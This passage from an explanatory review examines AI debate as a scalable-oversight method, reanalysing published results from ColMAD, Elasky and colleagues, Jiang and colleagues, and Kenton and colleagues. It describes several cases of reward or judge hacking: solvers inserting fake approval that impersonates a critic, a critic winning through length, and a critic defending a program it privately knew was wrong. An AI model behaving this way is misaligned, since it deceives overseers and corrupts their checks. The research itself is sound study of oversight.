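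They also tried ColMAD on other tasks with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It made no difference on school mathematics, where both models already scored about 90%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, ColMAD solved six with its largest budget and three with smaller budgets, while the better single model solved four. On a safety test, it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from roughly 10–32% to almost zero, though a system that refused everything would also score zero.

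### What the agreement step contributes

ColMAD differs from competitive debate in more than its instructions, because competitive debate in these comparisons apparently ran without step 2. On answerability, the published scores imply that GPT-4o-mini working alone caught 68 of the 87 faulty responses and DeepSeek-R1 working alone caught 47, so both must have caught at least 28 of them. Competitive debate between the two caught ten. It must therefore have reversed at least 18 correct verdicts on which both models had agreed, which could not have happened if the debate had stopped when they agreed.

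That is a failure of competitive debate, and it fits the earlier finding that a judge can do worse with a debate than without one. But it also means that collaboration alone does not explain the gap of 12 to 37 points. Some of the gap probably comes from leaving agreed verdicts untouched.

Voting is a better comparison because it also accepts any verdict the models agree on. When they differ, it picks one of their verdicts at random. Any difference between ColMAD and voting therefore comes from the debates. In the ten runs above, ColMAD was four F2 points ahead of voting. Whether that lead reflects better judgment depends on how F2 scores verdicts.

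### A rule that flags everything

More than 60% of GPT-4's responses in ReaLMistake contain an error, so the crude rule of flagging every response earns a high F2, as in the earlier example of 100 responses. If p is the share of faulty responses, the rule's scores are:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p) and F2 = 5p / (1 + 4p)

About 62% of GPT-4's responses across the three tasks contain an error, so flagging every response would give an average F1 of 77 and an average F2 of 89. Chen and colleagues don't report these averages, which are calculated here from their error rates. No protocol in their tables reaches an average F2 of 89 on GPT-4's responses, and ColMAD's best is 86.3. On Llama 2's responses, about 81% of which contain an error, flagging everything would give an F2 of 95.4, compared with ColMAD's best of 94.3.

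The human experts' F2 scores on the three tasks average 89.4, about the same as flagging everything, even though almost every response they flagged was faulty. On F1 the experts do clearly better, with 92 against 77 for flagging everything. (The paper's table swaps the experts' average F1 and F2.) ColMAD's average F1 beats flagging everything on only one of the six pairs, Llama with DeepSeek-R1, by about one point.

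So a higher F2 on this benchmark may mean that a method finds errors better, or only that it flags more. The published scores contain enough information to tell which. If there are E faulty responses and a method flags G responses, of which T are faulty, then:

F1 = 2T / (E + G) and F2 = 5T / (4E + G)

If E is known, the two scores determine T and G. For example, ColMAD with GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 78.38 and 90.06 on the mathematics problems, where 87 of the 140 responses were faulty. Solving the equations gives G = 135 and T = 87. ColMAD caught every error, but it also flagged 48 of the 53 correct responses.

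The next table applies this method to all three tasks, using the single-run scores from the earlier version. The fact-verification scores are consistent with 85 faulty responses instead of 88, so three seem to be missing from the test. The totals assume that no correct responses are missing.

| Method | Errors caught (of 259) | False alarms (of 158) | Right verdicts (of 417) | Average F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
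| Flag everything | 259 | 158 | 259 | 89 |
| ColMAD, GPT-4o-mini and Llama | 245 | 138 | 265 | 86.3 |
| ColMAD, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 | 233 | 104 | 287 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 228 | 121 | 265 | 82.2 |
| Llama alone | 226 | 117 | 267 | 81.7 |
| Vote, GPT-4o-mini and Llama | 226 | 122 | 262 | 81.5 |
| Competitive debate, same pair, Llama judging | 222 | 121 | 259 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 190 | 51 | 297 | 74.1 |
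| Competitive debate, same pair, GPT-4o-mini judging | 143 | 61 | 240 | 57.3 |

Compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, ColMAD with the even pair caught 17 more errors and raised 17 more false alarms, so the number of right verdicts was the same. GPT-4o-mini alone had passed 68 responses, 31 of them faulty. Flagging 34 of those 68 at random would have caught 15 or 16 more errors, only slightly fewer than the debates caught.

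DeepSeek-R1 alone gave the most right verdicts of any method in the table, but it has the second-lowest F2 because it flagged fewer responses. A ColMAD debate between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama had a higher F2 than Llama alone, which was the stronger of the two models on that measure. But the debate gave ten fewer right verdicts than DeepSeek-R1 alone, which gave far more than Llama.

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, ColMAD gave three more right verdicts than voting, which chose at random when the two models disagreed. With DeepSeek-R1 and either of those models, it gave two more. Debate helped much more when GPT-4o-mini was paired with Mistral, giving 21 more right verdicts than voting, but GPT-4o-mini alone did just as well as that debate.

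Most of the false alarms remained because the two models agreed on them. Of 158 correct responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 121 and Llama 117, so both must have wrongly flagged at least 80 of the same responses. ColMAD accepted all of these shared mistakes without a debate. The models had fewer missed errors in common, at most 14.

If a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, catching 17 more errors with ColMAD may justify adding 17 false alarms. But flagging a response whenever either model flags it at the start offers the same exchange with much less computation. This rule would catch at least as many errors as ColMAD, because ColMAD flags only responses that at least one of its two models flagged at the start. The debate could therefore help only by removing false alarms, and ColMAD with the even pair removed few of them. It flagged 383 of the 417 responses, so a person relying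 on it would have almost as much to check as before.

Exchanging the roles of GPT-4o-mini and Llama changed ColMAD's average F2 by only 0.03 points, compared with 22.88 points for competitive debate. Chen and colleagues take this stability as a sign of balanced transcripts that any competent judge can evaluate. But both judges flagged 383 responses, and two judges that accept nearly every accusation will get similar scores. Competitive debate still produced fewer right verdicts than ColMAD, by 25 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and by six with Llama.

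### Removing the three rules

For the removal test, Chen and colleagues ran ColMAD with GPT-4o-mini and Llama on GPT-4's responses. They removed the quotation rule first, then also the confidence figures, and finally the self-audits. The last three columns are this report's own calculations from the published F1 and F2 scores, as before.

| Rules in force | Mathematics F2 | Fact verification F2 | Answerability F2 | Average F2 | Errors caught | False alarms | Right verdicts |
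|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90.06 | 88.98 | 79.74 | 86.26 | 245 | 138 | 265 |
| Self-audit and confidence | 89.69 | 88.30 | 80.47 | 86.15 | 245 | 140 | 263 |
| Self-audit only | 89.21 | 86.72 | 82.09 | 86.01 | 244 | 138 | 264 |
| None | 89.88 | 84.05 | 82.80 | 85.58 | 242 | 135 | 265 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that each rule contributes to performance, and average F2 does fall at each step of the removal test. But the total fall is 0.68 points, while repeated runs of the same method typically differ from their mean by about 1.5 points, and the test appears to consist of one run per row. Without the rules, ColMAD caught three fewer errors and raised three fewer false alarms, so its number of right verdicts did not change.

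The average changed little, but fact verification scores fell by 4.93 points and answerability scores rose by 3.06. The rise is well within the normal variation for answerability, where scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 across ten seeds. The fall is harder to dismiss as chance, because fact verification scores had a standard deviation of only 1.3. Fact verification is also the task that supplies passages to quote, so one would expect quotation to help there.

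Quotation itself accounts for little of that fall, however. Removing the quotes lowered the fact-verification score by 0.68 points, or one fewer error caught. Also removing the confidence figures lowered it by another 1.58 points (two errors), and then removing the self-audits lowered it by another 2.67 (three errors). If any rule helped on this task, it was most likely the self-audit, but a difference of three responses in one run is weak evidence.

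The order in which Chen and colleagues removed the rules makes the results harder to interpret. They never removed the self-audit while keeping the other two rules, so its effect in the full protocol is unknown. Quotation may have looked unimportant because the self-audits and confidence figures compensated for its absence, or because the judge could read the passages anyway. Chen and colleagues list only these three rules as removed, so the debaters presumably still had to run decisive checks and acknowledge the opponent's strongest point, which overlaps with self-criticism.

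Chen and colleagues also use the test to argue that collaboration itself matters more than the rules. They compare ColMAD's score without any of the rules, 85.58, with 57.34 for competitive debate and 75.40 for consensus-seeking debate. Those two baselines do not match the revised main table. In the earlier version, they are the scores for debates judged by GPT-4o-mini, whereas the removal test starts from the score for debates judged by Llama. With Llama as judge, competitive debate scored 80.22. That reduces ColMAD's lead over competitive debate from 28 points to about five, and some of that lead may come from the agreement step.

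Quotation mattered more in Khan and colleagues' removal test, where the AI judge could not read the story. The results of the two tests are consistent if quotation helps mainly by giving the judge evidence it lacks, and so helps little when the judge already has the text.

### Misread requirements and confident claims

Chen and colleagues also used a rubric to check debaters' arguments for three faults. The competitive transcripts contained many instances of what they call fake evidence, in which a debater misinterprets the task's requirements to suit its side. Overconfident claims were also common. One debater called a response "fundamentally flawed", which led the judge to the wrong verdict. Consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other's arguments instead of checking them. ColMAD reduced all three faults, although some overconfident claims remained.

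Software that matches quotations can catch changes in wording, but it can miss a false claim about what a quotation means. Suppose the task requires that a problem's solution contain only whole numbers. A debater can quote that requirement exactly and then wrongly insist that it also rules out fractions in the question.

Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining overconfidence to the models' habit of expressing high confidence in claims they cannot verify. They suggest training that penalises confident statements about uncertain matters and rewards debaters for giving the judge information. ColMAD relies only on instructions and does not penalise a debater for a trivial self-audit or an inflated confidence figure. The paper does not report how often the stated confidence was right or whether the self-audits named real weaknesses.

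The last measurement helps show whether debate finds the error itself or only flags the response. For Llama and DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues compared the mistakes identified in the debate transcripts with those the human annotators had recorded. The figures are the percentage of recorded mistakes each method identified.

| Kind of mistake | Llama alone | DeepSeek-R1 alone | Competitive debate | ColMAD |
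|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of number | 17.6 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 44.1 |
| Required phrase missing | 50.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable problem | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Required content missing | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 | 28.6 |
| Calculation error | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |

ColMAD did at least as well as the other methods on every kind of mistake, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 alone is small. The percentages are consistent with as few as 65 recorded mistakes, in which case ColMAD identified three more than DeepSeek-R1 did. With the same two models, ColMAD flagged 84 of the 87 faulty mathematics problems (97%), but it identified at most 58% of the recorded mistakes of any one kind. Some of the difference may come from debaters finding a second, unrecorded fault, but many of the correct verdicts probably rested on a reason other than the actual error.

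## Tests on programming and logic problems with known answers

ColMAD's scores were hard to interpret because most of the responses it reviewed were faulty. Elasky and colleagues used tasks on which the debating models were usually right, and scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the two classes, right answers and wrong answers. The judge saw the full problem and answer, so debate could not help by revealing hidden text. Every judge in these experiments was an AI system.

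### A critic that may agree

In proposer-critic debate, one copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, examines the solution and records whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and neither may change position. A weaker model, the judge, separately labels the solution and the critic's position as correct or incorrect, so both debaters can win or both can lose.

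The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution for two rounds and nobody reviews it. Elasky and colleagues also ran a short version of each format. In short consultancy, the judge sees only the solution, which measures how well the judge does alone. In short debate, the judge also sees the critic's opening statement.

The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct.

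Such tests are only useful if the official answers are right. In an earlier experiment on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, AI judges accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the expected answer in the test was nine. Both debaters' programs gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. AI reviewers later found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

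### Gains on three pairs of models

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | AI judge (problems solved alone) | Debate's macro-F1 gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
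| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not, although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

The judge's instructions account for about half of the first gain. The judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test case before deciding. Sometimes it invented a failing case that contained arithmetic mistakes, and overruled two debaters who were both right. With simpler instructions, its macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4, while its score after debate hardly changed, so debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points. This is the safer estimate. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the logic tests with simpler instructions, so those gains may be inflated too.

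The next table shows which errors changed. Each figure is a percentage of all problems, and "alone" means the judge saw only the solution.

| Debater and AI judge | Missed errors: alone | Consultancy | Debate | False alarms: alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
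| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

On the three pairs where debate worked, it cut missed errors by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, without adding false alarms. These figures are shares of all problems, so they understate both the improvement and the errors that remained. Of the wrong solutions alone, the Qwen judge accepted about 61% after consultancy and still accepted 33% after debate. The figures were roughly 49% and 22% for Gemini, and 70% and 47% for Opus.

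With Opus as the judge, the result also depends on the baseline. When Opus read the proposer's defence, it rejected almost no correct solutions but accepted many more wrong ones than when it saw the solution alone. Adding the critic reversed most of that increase, but Opus still missed slightly more errors than it did with the solution alone. Compared with that baseline, debate helped Opus only by making it reject fewer correct solutions.

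### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table compares the pairs on both conditions. The macro-F1 scores are calculated from the published share of each kind of verdict. The checking rates are the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own work, such as tracing the program or testing the rule on an example.

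| Debater and AI judge | Macro-F1: judge alone | Macro-F1: critic | Checking: consultancy | Checking: debate | Checking: short debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66 | 86 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 74 | 90 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 62 | 74 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 79 | 73 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 73 | 74 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

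To be helpful, a critic must have an advantage over the judge, which is a more specific requirement than being good at checking. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but criticism from two of them did not help.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. A measure unrelated to the results would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures. In every pair, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The gpt-oss judge stopped checking when it had a critic, but that critic was worse than the judge, so the judge had little to gain from it. A better test would pair a strong critic with a judge that does not check.

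A more controlled experiment supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts of the first pair and replaced the judge with the debaters' own model, Qwen3.5-122B. The score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but the score after debate stayed at about 83. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

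On the three successful pairs, the judge's score after debate was within about three points of the critic's own score. A supervisor who adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might be dishonest, but these experiments did not include critics that were trying to mislead.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend an audit before relying on debate for a new kind of task. The supervisor would label a small sample of answers, compare the judge's performance with and without the critic, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the claims it is given. This is practical when experts can label a sample, but much harder when nobody can establish the quality of the work.

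### One review or a longer exchange

Debate uses more computing than consultancy, so the judge might benefit from the extra text rather than the criticism. To test this, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants solve each programming problem separately and defend their own solutions. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 69.5 with one consultant to 71.7 with two, a change that was not statistically significant. For the smaller pair, it fell from 69.4 to 63.8 (p = 0.003). At least on code, adding a second consultant was no substitute for having the solution reviewed. They did not run this comparison on the logic puzzles.

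The review could be brief, since on the three successful pairs the judge gave the same verdict in short and full debates on 94% to 99% of problems, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. Rebuttals had more influence on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way without improving its score. For the larger Qwen pair, a short debate cost about 2 cents per problem, consultancy 3.5 cents and a full debate 6 cents, excluding the cost of the original solution. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not cover.

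### Letting the debaters settle the dispute

Neither debater in these exchanges could change its position. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol that lets debaters change their minds:

1. Two different models answer a question separately.
2. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
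3. Each model reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They continue until they agree or reach five turns.
5. An AI judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

In the lease dispute, the crux would be whether Schedule 3 covers the whole site, which the manager could check by reading one line.

Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from the graduate-level sets GPQA and SuperGPQA and from the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two weak AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

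| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

After a debate with fixed positions, judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and model pair, but on average it did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model. A supervisor can use that strategy only if they know which model is stronger on disputed questions. Jiang and colleagues also tested a balanced sample in which each model was right about half the time. On that sample, always trusting the same model would score about 50%,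 while disagreement resolution averaged 59% and beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations.

The judge contributed almost nothing to these gains. The models reached agreement in 607 of the 619 completed exchanges, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in all but two of them. Accuracy therefore depended on how often the stronger models persuaded each other of the right answer, which makes the method a form of consensus-seeking debate. Only 12 disputes were left for the judge to decide, far too few to show whether reducing a dispute to its crux makes it easier to check.

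The drawback is that the judge also accepts mistakes the models share, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. Well over a third of the exchanges ended in a wrong answer. Stated confidence gave little warning, because GLM and Kimi reported high confidence almost as often when they settled on a wrong answer as on a right one. With stronger judges, debate outperformed disagreement resolution by about 3 to 4 points. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models cooperate in good faith, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine either protocol.

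Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in one study, could solve few logic puzzles, but it could test a proposed rule on each puzzle's worked examples. The hard science questions in the other study often allow no comparable check, which may be why weak judges gained so little from fixed-position debate there.

### A critic that found the bug and defended the program

Elasky and colleagues published three debates in full. In one, Qwen3.5-35B judged a solution to "Construct a tree". For this problem, a program receives two numbers, n and s, and must arrange n points in a tree so that the numbers of points at or below each point add up to s. If no such tree exists, it must print "No". With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point counts all three and each of the others counts at least itself. In general, the minimum is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below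 n, so for n = 3 and s = 3 it printed "Yes" and a tree whose total was 5.

When the judge saw only the program, it accepted it after retracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. The debate went as follows:

1. The critic traced five inputs. One was n = 2 and s = 2, for which it wrongly recorded that a tree exists. It agreed that the program was correct.
2. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out that two points must give a total of 3, so the program was wrong on that input. It then recalled an instruction to "always represent your position as correct" and wrote a speech defending the program. Its private reasoning stayed in the transcript, apparently by accident.
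3. The proposer dismissed inputs like this one as extreme cases.
4. The judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the printed tree had the wrong total, and rejected both the program and the critic's position with 95% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues say in their summary that the critic argued from the correct minimum. In the full record, the critic derived that minimum but argued for the opposite conclusion. The judge mentioned the critic's mistake on n = 2, so the leaked reasoning may have led the judge to the right kind of input. The ban on changing position gave the critic a reason to hide its doubt, which a self-audit would have allowed it to admit.

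The published logic debate went similarly. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into two corners of its answer, but then dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge raised the objection again and correctly rejected the answer.

In the third debate, "Blocked Points", the summary says the judge invented a check for the input 0 that the program lacked. In the full record, the program does contain this check. The critic had attacked a different program, which printed four times the input. These mismatches are a reason for caution about the checking rates, which one AI reviewer produced by reading transcripts, without a human spot-check.

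### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The program in "Blocked Points" failed its hidden tests, so the critic's disagreement counted as correct even though its stated reason was false. Macro-F1 gives that critic the same credit as one that found the bug.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other specialist subjects, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. They tested AI models without a debate, asking them whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. Another AI model compared the named errors with the experts' notes.

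| Material reviewed | Best model's verdicts (F1) | Flawed items where the best model named the error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 93.7 | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 79.9 | 69.1% |
| Mathematics | 87.2 | 87.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 97.0 | 76.8% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | Not scored | 40.1% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because only the first includes correct items. But models with similar scores on verdicts could differ widely in how well they named errors. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at saying what was wrong with them.

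The last row matches the critic's performance in "Blocked Points". In each argument, the verdict on whether a program works is correct but the explanation is faulty, and the reviewer must find the fault. The best model found it 40.1% of the time and human experts 26.4%. Ambiguity may explain some of the misses, since the experts often disagreed about what the main fault was. Still, reviewers seem to find it harder to spot bad reasoning when the conclusion is right.

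Mathematics raises the same difficulty when only the final answer counts. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues saw models reach correct answers through faulty steps, which critics then approved. They saw the same on recently released olympiad problems, so memorised answers were not the explanation. They left mathematics out of the main study because they could not tell from the final answer whether the critic had checked the reasoning.

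Programming problems make it possible to score a critic's reason as well as its verdict. If a critic says a program fails on a particular input, software can test the claim by running the program, much as a quote can be checked against a text. This would also catch invented bugs, which are a problem on these tasks. In Elasky and colleagues' study, critics wrongly rejected a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% for correct answers to the logic puzzles. The researchers attribute the difference to how easily a critic can write a plausible but false account of what a program does. Their judges had to check such accounts by hand.

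## Training experiments on mathematics problems

Elasky and colleagues measured judges on debates between fixed models. Training is a harder test because the debaters change. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. If a judge sets the reward, the model learns to produce answers the judge rewards, including those rewarded by mistake.

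Suppose a judge accepts almost any solution that ends with "an independent check confirmed this result". If only one ordinary solution in 200 ends that way, the weakness would barely affect the results of a test on fixed transcripts. In training, however, those solutions get higher rewards than the rest, so the model adds the sentence more and more often until the judge accepts nearly everything. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting more reward by exploiting errors in the reward rather than doing the task better. When the errors are the judge's, it is called judge hacking. The theorems about debate also leave this possibility open.

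All the judges in these training experiments were AI systems.

### Telling a hacked judge from a sound one

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, whose title refers to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Kenton and colleagues track hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

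TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts (missed errors), and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects (false alarms). A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no connection to the truth scores 0.

The table shows three invented judges, each reviewing 100 solutions of which 70 are correct.

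| Judge | Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | Share accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 9 | 72% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Hacked by the solver | 69 | 27 | 96% | 72% | 0.20 |
| Hacked by a critic | 7 | 1 | 8% | 36% | 0.11 |

In the second row, the solver's reward has risen by a third, although it solves no more problems than before. The judge's MCC has fallen by two-thirds, but its accuracy has dropped by only 12 points, because a judge that accepts every solution is right 70% of the time. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject almost everything.

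### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Each debate worked as follows:

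1. As the solver, the model reasons privately and writes out a solution.
2. As the critic, the same model reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem and the exchange, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets the rest. If the solver wins six votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

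The baseline has no critic, so the judge sees only the solution. As an upper bound, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model with software that compared its final answer with the known one. In all the other main runs, they used the known answers only to measure progress, because the method is meant for tasks where nobody knows the answer.

Users would receive only the solver's first answer, as in the 2018 proposal. In their account of the work, Kenton and colleagues therefore accept a critic that lies, provided the solver ends up giving correct and honest answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

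### Accuracy that lasts

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This figure is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences. The published intervals are compatible with values from roughly 15% to 75%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

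Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy soon peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Comparing the peaks makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice, because a developer could stop it at 72.6% only by checking its answers against the true ones. A developer who had the true answers would train on them directly, and one who didn't would see the reward rising and keep training.

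In the transcripts from training without a critic, the solver hacked the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so that the order depended only on which of the first seven letters remained, and got 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain,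 there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding up all the cases gives 704. The solution ended with several paragraphs of invented approval, including "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the instructions, but no critic had taken part. The judge accepted the answer of 128.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge by having it compare two solutions and, separately, by making the solver write in short numbered steps. In both cases, the model hacked the judge faster or more severely than in the baseline.

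They also noticed that rewards on training and held-out problems stayed closer together when an AI judge set the rewards than when known answers did. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, so the smaller gap is not necessarily an advantage. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, are more optimistic about a similar pattern. They evolved debaters' instructions for reading-comprehension debates without training the models. Instructions selected for winning did at least as well on the test questions as instructions selected for helping the judge find the truth, and their gaps between training and test accuracy were up to 14% smaller. A judge's weaknesses alone would not explain this result, because the gap is in accuracy instead of reward, but a small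 gap is reassuring only if test accuracy is also high.

### Limits on what the critic can write

The critic also hacked the judge, apparently through sheer length. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

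The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate.

A short critique can be enough to convince a judge that an answer is wrong. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The solver answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the solver's figure depended on a sum that no three positive numbers satisfying the conditions could produce. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. However, the explanation of an error might not fit within the length limits if it takes several steps, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can stop a critic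 from giving detail that would help the judge.

Limiting the length did not make the critic honest. Its instructions called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. The reward explains this, because confirming a correct solution gives the votes to the solver, while a quibble about whether the problem was about real or complex numbers sometimes wins the critic one or two.

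The same pressure can also remove bad behaviour. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and the solver reached a similar peak accuracy. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one instructed to do so.

Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that someone can check, such as a failing test case, and allowing them to agree. The mathematics runs suggest that allowing critics to agree is not enough if they lose their reward by doing so. Elasky and colleagues' protocol lets both sides win, so a critic can agree and keep its reward, but they did not use the protocol's verdicts to train a model. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs, but the results were no better than with no critic.

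### When a rebuttal helped

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a weaker judge would gain more from a longer debate by switching off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than 50 words. They compared the solver alone, the solver with a critic, and a version in which the solver could also reply to the critique. Each extra turn made the judge's MCC more stable and the solver more accurate. With the reply, the solver came close to its accuracy under the normal judge with a critic. Adding a reply had made no difference under the normal judge.

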